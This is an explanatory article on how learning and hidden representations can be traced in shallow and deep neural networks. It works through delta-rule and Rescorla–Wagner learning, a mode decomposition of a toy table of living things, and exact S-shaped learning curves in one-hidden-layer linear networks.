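# How learning and internal representations can be traced in shallow and deep neural networks

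## What is there to follow when a neural network learns?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small calculating units and adjustable connections between them. A programmer supplies examples and sets the connections to random strengths, rather than writing out the rule that turns an input into an output. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts those strengths until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Researchers call the way a network changes during training its learning dynamics.

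In a small network, a person can follow training one adjustment at a time and often say why each one happened. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of connection strengths. A computer can log changes to these too, but it is much harder to tell from the log why they happened. Starting with a network small enough to work through by hand makes the difference easier to see.

### A network of three units

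A simple network might have three units in a row. The first stands for "canary" and has the value 1 when the item is a canary and 0 otherwise. The last stands for "can fly" and should be near 1 for things that fly. The unit between them has no label. A unit's value is called its activity. Each connection multiplies the activity passing through it by a number called its weight.

Units are arranged in an input layer, an output layer, and any number of hidden layers in between. Here each layer has a single unit, but layers normally have many. Each unit adds up the signals it receives from the previous layer and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without such a nonlinearity, any stack of layers could do no more than a single set of weights. Networks without one are called linear networks,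 and theorists like them because the equations describing their training are easier to solve.

Suppose the first weight is 0.5 and the second 0.4. With "canary" switched on, the hidden unit's activity is 0.5 and the output is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The desired output is 1. A loss function expresses this shortfall as a single number to reduce. Here the loss is half the squared difference, ½ × (1 − 0.2)² = 0.32. With more outputs and examples, the loss is the sum of this quantity over all of them.

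Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce the loss. For each weight, it uses the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. These rates together form the gradient, and gradient descent adjusts each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the rates efficiently by working backwards from the output. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that backpropagation could train useful hidden units.

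In the example, the error at the output is 0.8. Multiplying the error by the activity that came through the second weight gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for that weight. For the first weight, carrying the error back through the second weight gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which is then multiplied by the input activity and the slope of the hidden unit's activation function, both equal to 1 here. With a step size of 0.1, the second weight rises from 0.4 to 0.44 and the first from 0.5 to 0.532. The output is now about 0.234 and the loss about 0.293. Training consists of many such steps.

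Each weight's change depends on the other weight. The first weight's step contained the value of the second, and the second weight's step contained the hidden activity, which depends on the first. With more layers, the step for any one weight depends on the weights between it and the output, the activity coming into it, and every example in the data.

### Shallow and deep

Here a shallow network has at most one hidden layer, and a deep network has two or more. Usage varies in the literature. The textbook chapter *Shallow Networks and Shallow Learning* uses "shallow" only for networks without hidden units, while Shiu (2024), in *PHY 835*, a university course on machine learning in physics, uses it for networks with a single hidden layer.

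*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) is the paper most likely to cause confusion. It calls a network with one hidden layer "deep" and a network with none "shallow", because it studies what changes when a network has two sets of weights instead of one. Under the definition used here, both are shallow. Papers also count layers differently. Saxe and colleagues count rows of units, so they describe their one-hidden-layer network as having three layers. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) counts sets of weights and calls the same design a two-layer network.

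Shiu explains that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function to a chosen precision, but may need an impractically large number of hidden units. People build deep networks because they can produce a more finely divided function from the same number of weights.

### Units with a meaning and units without one

Saxe and colleagues illustrate their theory with a data set of four living things and five properties:

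| | can move | can fly | can swim | has bark | has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A network for this table has four input units, one per item, and five output units, one per property. The modeller decides what each of these units stands for, and the arithmetic does not depend on that choice. If the modeller swapped the canary and oak units throughout the data, training would proceed in the same way with the two labels swapped. The inputs and outputs are fixed in the sense that training changes the weights but not the labels.

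Nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit will represent. Rumelhart and colleagues (1986) defined hidden units as those whose states the task does not specify, so training has to determine when each one should be active and therefore what it represents. They did not count the intermediate units of perceptrons, an earlier kind of network, as truly hidden, because a designer had set those units' incoming connections by hand. Their earlier paper *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985) states that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and must rely on the coding that the outside world provides.

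Because of the labels, it makes sense to call a network shallow if it has at most one hidden layer and deep if it has more. With no hidden layer, every weight connects two labelled units, and the weight from "canary" to "can fly" is the strength of that association. The table above needs 20 such weights. With a hidden layer of three units, there are 27 weights, each with a label at only one end. With two or more hidden layers, some weights connect two unlabelled units, and their values can't be interpreted until someone has worked out what those units do.

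Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on the family trees of two families, one English and one Italian, whose trees had the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the coding did not indicate nationality or age. The network was deep, with three hidden layers between input and output. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it also got the other four right.

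Six hidden units received their input directly from the units for people. One learned to separate the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. The researchers could see this from the weights, because each weight linked a hidden unit to the unit for a named person. They had also shrunk all weights slightly at every step, partly to make them easier to interpret. They did not interpret the twelve units in the central layer this way, which have no direct connections to labelled units.

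Current deep networks still have inputs and outputs with fixed meanings. An image classifier's inputs are the brightness values of pixels, and a language model's outputs are scores for possible next pieces of text. But a label such as "brightness of pixel 3,012" is much less informative than "canary", and there are many more layers of unlabelled units between the inputs and outputs.

### Weights, function and representation

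One might follow a network's weights, its input-output function and its representations through training. The input-output function determines which output the network gives for each input. A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a hidden layer.

Anyone who has the network's weights and layout can compute its function and representations, but neither the function nor the representations alone determine the weights. In the earlier three-unit network with weights 0.5 and 0.4, doubling the first weight and halving the second keeps the output for "canary" at 0.2 but raises the hidden activity from 0.5 to 1. Changing only the second weight changes the output but not the representation.

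Braun and colleagues worked out how far this freedom goes in linear networks with one hidden layer by deriving equations for the complete set of weights that solve a given task as well as possible. Within this set, the weights and hidden representations can change continuously while the outputs on the training data stay exactly the same. For a task about items in a hierarchy, they picked a solution whose hidden representations, plotted as points, outline an elephant. The network still solves the task, but its hidden representations don't reflect the hierarchy.

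This freedom has limits. Among solutions whose weights have the smallest possible sum of squares, the data alone determine how similar any two items are in the hidden layer, though individual hidden units can still differ between solutions. Braun and colleagues also found that networks must use representations that reflect the task if they have to withstand random disturbance of their weights, but not if they only have to withstand noise in their inputs. Their simulations of nonlinear networks showed the same pattern. Correct answers alone are therefore no evidence that a hidden layer reflects the structure of the task.

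### What would count as following them?

An account of any of the three could be a description, a prediction or an explanation, and some of these are harder to get than others. A small network from the 1985 report by Rumelhart and colleagues illustrates the difference. Its output should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. This task is known as exclusive-or, and no network without hidden units can do it. Each input connects to the network's one hidden unit with a weight of +1, and directly to the output with a weight of +1. The hidden unit switches on when its total input exceeds 1.5, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. The output switches on when its total input exceeds 0.5.

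Those five weights and two thresholds describe the network completely. The explanation is that the hidden unit detects when both inputs are on and then cancels their effect on the output. This can be tested by removing the hidden unit. The output should then wrongly switch on when both inputs are on, and it does, because 1 + 1 is more than 0.5.

Describing how a network's weights change during training only requires logging their values. Predicting them requires a formula that gives the weights at a later time from the data and the starting weights, without running the training. Such formulas exist for some shallow networks. Explaining a change in the weights means identifying the regularity in the data that produced it, such as the fact that canaries and salmon can both move.

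The input-output function becomes hard even to describe as networks grow. Twenty numbers describe it for the four living things, but nobody can list a classifier's answer to every possible image, so any description covers only a sample of those answers. We would most like to predict which mistakes the network makes at each stage of training, and on which new inputs.

Representations are easy to record but hard to explain. To explain one, researchers have to work out what a pattern of activity encodes and what later layers do with it. They usually call an encoded property a feature, but they have not agreed on a formal definition. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists finding one among the field's open problems.

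In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) proposed compactness as a test for all such accounts. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights that nobody understands, although everything about them is available. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid losing by following three rules, whereas nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that trained networks are mostly like Go, because the world those networks learn about is full of particulars that no rule summarises. They noted that networks that classify photographs could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not understand even the compressed versions. They advised neuroscientists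 to concentrate, at least for the moment, on how brains develop and learn. They thought that understanding a trained artificial network might prove impossible, but that researchers might want to start trying.

The test of compactness seems too strict for many purposes. Lillicrap and Kording mean a description that could itself do the task, like a set of instructions for playing Go. Someone who wants to know why a network confuses two kinds of bird needs a much less complete description. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) takes the milder position that a satisfying description of a trained network may not exist, but that it is reasonable to expect at least one shorter than the full list of weights and activity values.

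### Complexity without opacity

Whoever trains a neural network can see everything inside it, although people often call these networks black boxes. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) made this point by comparing artificial networks with the brain. Researchers know every connection in an artificial network, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole history of training examples, but they still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network.

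Simon and colleagues make the same observation about current systems. Four ingredients characterise a learning system: the architecture, the data, the loss, and the learning rule together with its starting weights. All four are explicit, and researchers can record every weight, activity, gradient and loss value during training. They write that "the central challenge is not *opacity*, but *complexity*". The ingredients interact, so the equations of training are nonlinear and tie huge numbers of weights together, and the data are hard to describe simply.

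Logging a network of 100 billion weights at each of 100,000 training steps would produce ten quadrillion numbers, which would describe the training but not explain it. Simon and colleagues consider a theory that tracks individual weights in practical systems nearly hopeless. They expect progress from coarser quantities, much as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature rather than by its individual molecules. Lillicrap and Kording had earlier questioned this comparison for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable while each neuron may be unique. Whether artificial units are interchangeable enough for the comparison to hold is partly an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between networks. Simon and colleagues recommend starting with cases simple enough to solve exactly, as physicists often do.

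## How does a network without a hidden layer learn?

In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a rule for training networks without a hidden layer. People now call it the delta rule or the Widrow–Hoff rule. After each example, it changes a weight w by

Δw = η × (y − ŷ) × x

Here x is the activity of the input, y is the desired output, ŷ is the network's actual output, and η (eta) is the step size. The rule is gradient descent on half the squared error, as in the three-unit network, but there is only one weight between input and output, so no second weight multiplies the step. The other weights affect the step only through ŷ, the sum of the signals from all active inputs.

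Suppose the weight from "canary" to "can fly" starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The first canary example raises it to 0.1, the second to 0.19 and the third to 0.271. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining error.

*An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* (Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule for inputs and outputs that are either on or off. If an input is off, its weights stay the same. If it is on, its weight to an output that should be on changes by η(1 − ŷ), and its weight to an output that should be off changes by η(0 − ŷ). Hoppe and colleagues call the inputs cues and the outputs outcomes. They count each row of units as a layer, so their "two-layer" networks have only inputs and outputs, with no hidden layer.

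### The same rule in animal learning

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed almost the same rule to explain conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a light precedes food or a shock. In their version, the strength V of the association between a cue and an outcome changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

where ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present and λ is the most that the outcome can support. The number α stands for how noticeable the cue is, and β is a learning rate that may depend on whether the outcome occurs. If V is a weight, then ΣV is the network's output ŷ and λ is the desired output y. Setting αβ to a single number η gives the delta rule. In *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, the Rescorla–Wagner equation appears in exactly this form, as a learning rate times the input times the prediction error.

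The rule's best-known success is explaining blocking. Leon Kamin trained rats to expect a shock after a light, then presented the light and a tone together before the shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the tone, although a shock followed it every time.

The delta rule reproduces this result. After the first stage, the light has a weight of 1 and the tone has a weight of 0. When they appear together, the network's output is 1 + 0 = 1, which is already correct, so the error is zero and the tone gains no weight. Without the first stage, both weights would start at 0 and rise together until each reached 0.5. The tone would then have had the same number of pairings with the shock but a different weight, so the rule does more than count pairings.

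The rule also makes some wrong predictions. If cues A and B first appear together and A then appears alone, A's weight rises from 0.5 to 1. B's weight stays at 0.5, because the rule never changes the weight of an absent cue. But experiments with this order have found that the response to B weakens.

Two cues that always occur together also pose a problem for the delta rule. According to *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, the rule divides the credit equally between them, but in experiments one cue gets all of it. Rescorla and Wagner could produce an unequal split by giving the cues different values of α. Hoppe and colleagues object that this risks circularity, because learning is supposed to explain why some cues come to stand out, and setting α differently for each cue presupposes that they already do. They recommend the plain delta rule, so that any effect must come from the rule itself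 or from the training examples.

The model nevertheless spread well beyond animal learning, to verbal learning, social psychology, human category learning and even colour aftereffects (Siegel and Allan, 1996, *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*).

### Four living things and seven properties

To see the structure of a whole data set in the weights, it helps to extend the earlier table of living things by two properties. "Can grow" applies to all four items, and "has roots" to both plants:

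| | grow | move | roots | fly | swim | bark | petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This example adapts one from Saxe and colleagues, whose simulations used the same pattern of ones and zeros multiplied by a constant. The network has four inputs, seven outputs and 28 weights. Only one input is on at a time, so the cues do not compete, and each weight should end up equal to its entry in the table.

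Singular value decomposition rewrites any such table as a sum of simpler tables, called modes. Each mode consists of a pattern over the items, a matching pattern over the properties, and a strength called a singular value. A mode's contribution to an entry is the item's number in the first pattern times the property's number in the second, times the strength. Each pattern has length 1, meaning that its squared numbers add up to 1. The item patterns of different modes are at right angles to one another, and so are the property patterns.

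This data set has four modes. The first has a strength of √7, or about 2.65, and gives all four items the same number. It captures what is true of living things on average. The second has a strength of √3, or about 1.73, with positive numbers for the animals and negative ones for the plants. The last two each have a strength of 1. One separates the canary from the salmon, and the other separates the oak from the rose. Because these two are equally strong, mixing them would give an equally valid decomposition, but the unmixed version is easier to read. The squared strengths add up to 12, the number of ones in the table, and the first mode accounts for 7 of that total.

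The "can fly" column shows how the modes combine:

| | all items (√7) | animals against plants (√3) | canary against salmon (1) | oak against rose (1) | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Salmon | ¼ | ¼ | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | ¼ | −¼ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rose | ¼ | −¼ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One living thing in four can fly, so the first mode contributes ¼ everywhere. The second raises the value to ½ for animals and lowers it to 0 for plants. The third distinguishes the canary from the salmon.

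### The exact course of learning

If the network sees each item once per pass through the data, each weight changes in one pass by η times the difference between its entry in the table and its current value. If the steps are small, one can treat training as continuous and describe it with a differential equation. This limit is called gradient flow.

If all weights start at zero, the network's weights are at every moment a sum of the same four modes as the data, only with smaller strengths. Write s for a mode's strength in the data and b(t) for its strength in the network after t passes. Then

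db/dt = (s − b)/τ, with τ = 1/η

The gap between s and b shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so it decays exponentially:

b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ))

A mode reaches half its final strength when e^(−t/τ) = ½, at t = τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ. This time does not depend on the strength s. With a step size of 0.01, τ is 100 passes, so every mode reaches half its final strength after about 69 passes. A strong mode has further to go, but its error is proportionally larger, so it also grows proportionally faster.

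Stronger modes take slightly longer to come within a fixed distance of their final values. To come within 0.01, the strongest mode takes about 5.6τ and the weakest about 4.6τ.

Since all modes grow at the same pace, the contributions to any entry keep the same proportions throughout training. Halfway through, the three contributions to "salmon can fly" are ⅛, ⅛ and −¼, which still add up to zero. Saxe and colleagues proved that for data like these, a network without a hidden layer never wrongly predicts during training that salmon can fly. One could solve for each of the 28 weights separately here, without modes. The modes become necessary with a hidden layer, where learning curves are S-shaped and stronger modes are learned first.

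### When inputs occur together

The solution is this simple because each item has its own input and appears equally often. In general, the equation for the weights W is

τ dW/dt = Σyx − WΣx

Here the table Σyx shows how strongly each output correlates with each input, and the table Σx shows how strongly the inputs correlate with one another. Both are summed over one pass. For the four living things, Σx has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it has no effect.

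The network learns more frequent items faster. *Position* (2025), which argues for solving linear models first, derives the exponential curve for uncorrelated inputs with different average squared activity. Each weight approaches its target at a rate proportional to its input's average squared activity. If canaries appeared three times per pass and the other items once, the canary's weights would reach the halfway point in a third of the time, at about 0.23τ.

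Correlated inputs have a bigger effect, because their weights no longer develop independently. In a version of the blocking experiment that mixes the two kinds of trial, each pass contains A alone and A with B, both followed by the outcome. The only weights that predict both trials correctly are 1 for A and 0 for B. But B's weight starts at zero and rises to about 0.27 at 0.86τ before falling back towards zero. At first, increasing B's weight helps to reduce the error. As A's weight grows, their combined prediction becomes too large, and the rule lowers B's weight.

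B's weight still follows an exact formula, 0.45(e^(−0.38t/τ) − e^(−2.62t/τ)). The two rates come from two combinations of A and B that the network learns at different speeds. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) gives the solution for any number of correlated inputs, including the case with a penalty on large weights. Someone watching only B's weight would see it rise and fall without any change in the training data, and would need to know about A to explain it.

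Training stops changing the weights when WΣx = Σyx. This is the equation of ordinary linear regression, so training ends at the least-squares solution, the weights with the smallest total squared error this kind of network can reach. If the step size is fixed and the examples conflict, the weights keep fluctuating around that solution.

If some inputs always occur together, several sets of weights fit equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that gradient flow from zero then ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Two cues that always appear together therefore end at 0.5 each, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². In classic blocking, training on the pair starts with weights of 1 and 0, which are already a solution, so they don't change. The final weights thus depend on the order of training as well as the data.

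### Reading the weights in psychology and linguistics

Psychologists and linguists still use these networks, mostly because they can say what each weight connects and watch it change. Hoppe and colleagues demonstrate this with a small simulation in which a network sees an animal's features and has to predict the word "dog" or "rabbit". Some dogs are big and wag their tails, some are small and wag their tails, and some are small and bark. The rabbits are small and hop. From zero weights, the delta rule leads to this solution:

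| | big | small | tail-wagging | barking | hopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| "rabbit" | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Every big animal in the data is a dog, yet "big" has a smaller weight to "dog" than "barking" does, and the same weight as "small". This is because every animal is either big or small, and the other features already separate the species. When Hoppe and colleagues switched off the competition between cues, so that each weight could approach 1 independently of the others, the weights became simple conditional probabilities. The probability of "dog" was 1 given "big" and two thirds given "small". A weight in the full network is easy to look up, but it measures how useful a cue is given all the others, so adding or removing a cue can change it.

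They also reversed the task, so that the network received the word first and predicted the features. In a second data set, most dogs were big and most rabbits small, with a few exceptions. Averaged over 100 simulations, the network trained from features to words always chose "dog" for a small barking animal. The network trained from words to features chose this animal with a probability of 0.06 after "dog" and 0.29 after "rabbit". A single word has no other cues to compete with, so its weights settle at how often each feature occurs with it, and "small" occurs mostly with rabbits. In experiments, the order of words and objects has affected human learning too. *Order Matters! Influences of Linear Order on Linguistic Category Learning* applies the same learning rule to linguistic categories and stores the complete set of weights after every trial.

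Hoppe and colleagues describe a case in which such a record explains a mistake that children make. A network learned English plurals from cues such as "several things" and "several mice". Most plurals end in -s, so the general cue first acquired a strong weight to that ending, and the network produced regular endings for irregular nouns. The more specific cue outweighed the general one only later, and the network then predicted "mice".

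Linguists have extended the approach to whole vocabularies. Naive discriminative learning uses the Rescorla–Wagner equations with cues and outcomes that are either present or absent. *Discrimination in lexical decision* derives measures from such a network to study how people decide whether a string of letters is a word. Linear discriminative learning instead represents a word's meaning as a list of numbers. In *How trial-to-trial learning shapes mappings in the mental lexicon*, the cues are three-letter sequences, with # marking the edge of a word, so "aback" activates #ab, aba, bac, ack and ck#.

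Researchers can use regression to calculate the end point of learning in a network without a hidden layer, or they can train the network word by word. The calculation usually counts every word once. In the word-by-word training that *Frequency effects in linear discriminative learning* describes, a word with a frequency of 100 appears 100 times, so common words gain an early advantage that the calculated end point leaves out.

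*Analyzing Finnish Inflectional Classes through Discriminative Lexicon and Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a model of speaking for Finnish nouns that maps 300 numbers representing a word's meaning to 3,103 three-letter groups. Without a hidden layer, this mapping takes 930,900 weights. The paper argues that a linear mapping from so few inputs to so many outputs cannot be precise, and that a network with several layers does better. But training the larger network with realistic word frequencies would require processing some 10 million words one at a time, so the study returned to the linear mapping for questions about frequency.

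The 300 numbers are also much harder to interpret than "canary" or "barking". They come from a program that places words with similar uses close together, and no single number has an agreed meaning. Each of the 930,900 weights therefore has a clear label at only one end, even though the network has no hidden layer. *Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (2026) still prefers linear mappings, arguing that hidden units would add another stage that may have no linguistic interpretation.

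### Exclusive-or and the choice of inputs

No choice of weights from A and B can solve exclusive-or, where the output should be on for either input alone but not for both. Each weight must be large enough to switch the output on by itself, so the two together also switch it on, whatever the threshold. The least-squares weights are both ⅓, which gives an output of ⅓ for each input alone and ⅔ for the pair, although the output should be higher for each input alone.

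Animal researchers call a version of this task negative patterning, in which each of two signals predicts food but the two together do not. It was evidence against the Rescorla–Wagner model, and *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Miller, Barnet and Grahame, 1995) reviews it in a survey of the model's successes and failures. Hoppe and colleagues think that a better choice of cues removes some of those failures, but that most involve problems unsuited to a network this simple.

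The network's failure on exclusive-or may match how people learn in some settings. Hoppe and colleagues report an experiment by Gureckis and Love in which people saw sequences where every third element was the exclusive-or of the previous two. Neither the people nor a network without a hidden layer learned the pattern well. A network with a hidden layer and feedback connections did learn it, but it was much slower than people to learn an easier sequence.

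A modeller can also make exclusive-or learnable by adding a third input that is on only when A and B are both on. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 then solve the problem. The added input does the job of the hidden unit in the earlier hand-built network. The delta rule finds the weights, but the modeller has already decided that the combination matters. Adding an input for every possible combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 cues have more than a million combinations.

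The choice of inputs matters even when the task is easy. If someone adds a fifth input for a robin to the trained network of living things, that input's weights start at zero, so the network predicts nothing about the robin, however well it has learned about canaries. If the modeller had instead described the animals by features such as feathers and scales, the robin would have shared the feathers input with the canary, and the network would have predicted that the robin can fly. Both networks learn by the same rule, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of inputs.

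## What changes when one hidden layer is added?

A hidden layer of linear units adds nothing to what a network can compute, so the network for the four living things can end up with the same 28 predictions as before. But the layer changes how the network learns. It now learns broad distinctions well before fine ones, and for part of training it wrongly predicts that salmon can fly.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived formulas for this route in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). That paper, like the 2018 one, calls these networks "deep".

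### From 44 weights to four small networks

Write W1 for the weights from the inputs to the hidden units and W2 for the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. The output is then y = W2·W1·x. With very small steps, gradient descent on the squared error becomes

τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀ(Σyx − W2W1Σx)

τ dW2/dt = (Σyx − W2W1Σx)W1ᵀ

The symbol ᵀ means that a table's rows and columns are swapped, and τ is again one divided by the step size. The bracket measures the remaining error. In a network without a hidden layer, the bracket is the whole right-hand side, with W in place of W2W1. With a hidden layer, the bracket in each equation is also multiplied by the other set of weights, so the equations are nonlinear even though every unit is linear.

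With four hidden units, the network has 44 weights that all change together. This large problem splits into smaller ones under two conditions. First, the inputs must be whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equally strong, so that Σx has no effect. The inputs for the four living things meet this condition. Second, the starting weights must be aligned with the modes of the data. Each item pattern then has its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others, and this direction connects only to the matching property pattern.

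In symbols, the data are Σyx = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are the item patterns, the columns of U are the property patterns, and S has the strengths on its diagonal. An aligned start has the form W1 = R A Vᵀ and W2 = U B Rᵀ. A and B have entries only on their diagonals, and R is a rotation that assigns a hidden direction to each mode. Substituting these into the equation for W1 makes U, V and R cancel, which leaves τ dA/dt = B(S − BA). The equation for W2 simplifies in the same way. Every table that remains is diagonal, so each mode has its own pair of equations:

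τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here a is the weight from the mode's item pattern to the hidden layer, and b is the weight from the hidden layer to the mode's property pattern. (In the network without a hidden layer, b stood for the strength of a whole mode.) These equations are the same as those for the three-unit network from "canary" to "can fly", except that the desired output is s instead of 1. The 44 weights therefore behave like four separate three-unit networks, one for each mode.

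If the hidden directions of two modes overlap at the start, the equations contain extra terms that push these directions apart until they are at right angles. Saxe and colleagues therefore describe these terms as competition.

### An S-shaped learning curve

Multiplying the equation for a by a and the equation for b by b makes their right-hand sides equal. So a² and b² change at the same rate, and a² − b² stays constant throughout training.

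This makes it possible to predict the final weights. The three-unit network started with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, so a² − b² = 0.09. Training ends when ab = 1, and the only positive weights that satisfy both equations are about a = 1.02 and b = 0.98. Steps of finite size change a² − b² slightly. After the single step of 0.1 worked through earlier, it is 0.0894.

The strength of the mode in the network is the product u = ab. Its rate of change follows from the two equations:

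τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

Without a hidden layer, the strength of a mode obeys the same equation with 1 in place of a² + b². With one, the speed of learning depends on how much the network has already learned. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and a² + b² is 2u. This gives

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

which is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. Starting from u₀, its solution is

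u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

A small u grows slowly at first, because both weights are small and each slows the other down. Growth then speeds up, and it slows again as the error runs out. The mode reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

The strength s now appears in the denominator, so the network learns stronger modes sooner.

The formula assumes linear units, squared error, very small steps, whitened inputs, aligned starting weights and a = b. It holds for any positive u₀, but the curve is S-shaped only when u₀ is small. The formula is also a good approximation for small random starting weights, even though these are neither exactly aligned nor exactly equal. Saxe and colleagues could relax the whitening condition in the narrow case where the input correlations follow the same item patterns as the task. If canaries appeared three times per pass, the modes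 of the network with a hidden layer would no longer separate, although the network without one would still have a simple exact solution.

### Four living things, learned in stages

Suppose every mode of the four-item data starts at u = 0.001. The mode that all living things share has strength √7 and reaches its halfway point at about 1.49τ. The distinction between animals and plants, with strength √3, reaches its halfway point at 2.15τ. The distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose, each with strength 1, reach theirs at 3.45τ. With a step size of 0.01, these times are 149, 215 and 345 passes. Without a hidden layer, every mode reaches its halfway point at 0.69τ, or 69 passes.

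A smaller starting value spreads the stages further apart. From u = 0.000001, the modes reach half their final strength at 2.79τ, 4.15τ and 6.91τ. But the rise from 10% to 90% of a mode's final strength takes 2.2τ/s from either starting value. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the wait before each rise but don't slow the rise, so the learning curve looks more like a series of sudden steps.

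The next table shows how much of each mode the network has learned, starting from 0.001, and what it predicts about flying:

| Time | all items | animals against plants | canary against salmon | "canary can fly" | "salmon can fly" | "oak can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2τ | 94% | 37% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 3τ | 100% | 95% | 29% | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
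| 4τ | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 5τ | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The prediction that salmon can fly rises to about 0.38 at 2.6τ and then falls towards zero. When this prediction peaks, the network has mostly learned what separates animals from plants, but little of what separates the canary from the salmon. Half the animals in the data can fly, so 0.5 would be the best prediction for an animal of unknown species. The prediction for the oak also rises at first, to about 0.15, then falls once the network distinguishes plants from animals. The total error decreases throughout, even while the error on the salmon grows.

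Saxe and colleagues (2018) compare these temporary errors with false beliefs that children sometimes hold, such as that worms have bones. Nobody teaches children this, and some psychologists have taken such beliefs as evidence against theories in which children simply accumulate associations. But gradual error correction can produce a false prediction even when the data are correct and never change, as it does in this network. The mathematics cannot establish whether children's mistakes arise in this way.

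### Plateaus and saddle points

The loss for these data starts at almost exactly 6. It would be 2.5 if the network had learned only the mode shared by all items, 1 if it had also learned the one separating animals from plants, and 0 at the end of training. When training starts from very small weights, the loss stays near each of these values for a while before dropping to the next. When it starts from 0.001, the stages overlap too much to produce clear plateaus at 2.5 and 1.

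On a plateau, learning is very slow because the network is close to a saddle point. If a and b are both zero for some mode, neither can change, because each rate of change contains the other weight as a factor. This is a saddle point rather than a minimum because the loss falls if both weights move slightly in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Saxe and colleagues credit Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik with showing in 1989 that linear networks with one hidden layer have such saddle points but no local minima apart from the best solutions.

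A narrow hidden layer limits how many modes the network can learn, because each mode needs its own hidden direction. A network with two hidden units learns only the two strongest modes. It would learn that all four items can grow and that only animals can move, but for both the canary and the salmon it would predict 0.5 for flying and 0.5 for swimming.

Relearning can also lead to a saddle point. Suppose the labels for the canary and the salmon had been swapped, and are corrected after training. The correction leaves three modes unchanged and reverses the canary-against-salmon mode, so its strength must go from 1 to −1. Without a hidden layer, the strength passes smoothly through zero. With one, the strength is the product of a and b, which are equal and shrink together until both reach zero. The product can't become negative while they are equal, so the network's prediction for flying ends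 up at 0.5 for both animals.

Braun, Dominé and colleagues, in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (2022), proved that reversal learning fails in this way under gradient flow. In their simulations, rounding errors made the weights slightly unequal, so the network eventually escaped the saddle point, but learning slowed dramatically near it.

### How items move apart in the hidden layer

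When a and b are equal, both are √u. An item's hidden representation therefore has one coordinate per mode, equal to √u(t) times the item's value in that mode's item pattern. Since the patterns never change, the four strengths alone determine how the representation develops.

All four items start close to the same point and stay close while the mode they share moves them together. Then the animals move away from the plants, and later the canary separates from the salmon and the oak from the rose. At 2τ, the canary is about 2.6 times as far from the oak as from the salmon. By the end of training, this ratio falls to about 1.2. Psychologists call this separation of broad categories before narrower ones progressive differentiation, and many have argued that children's concepts develop in the same order.

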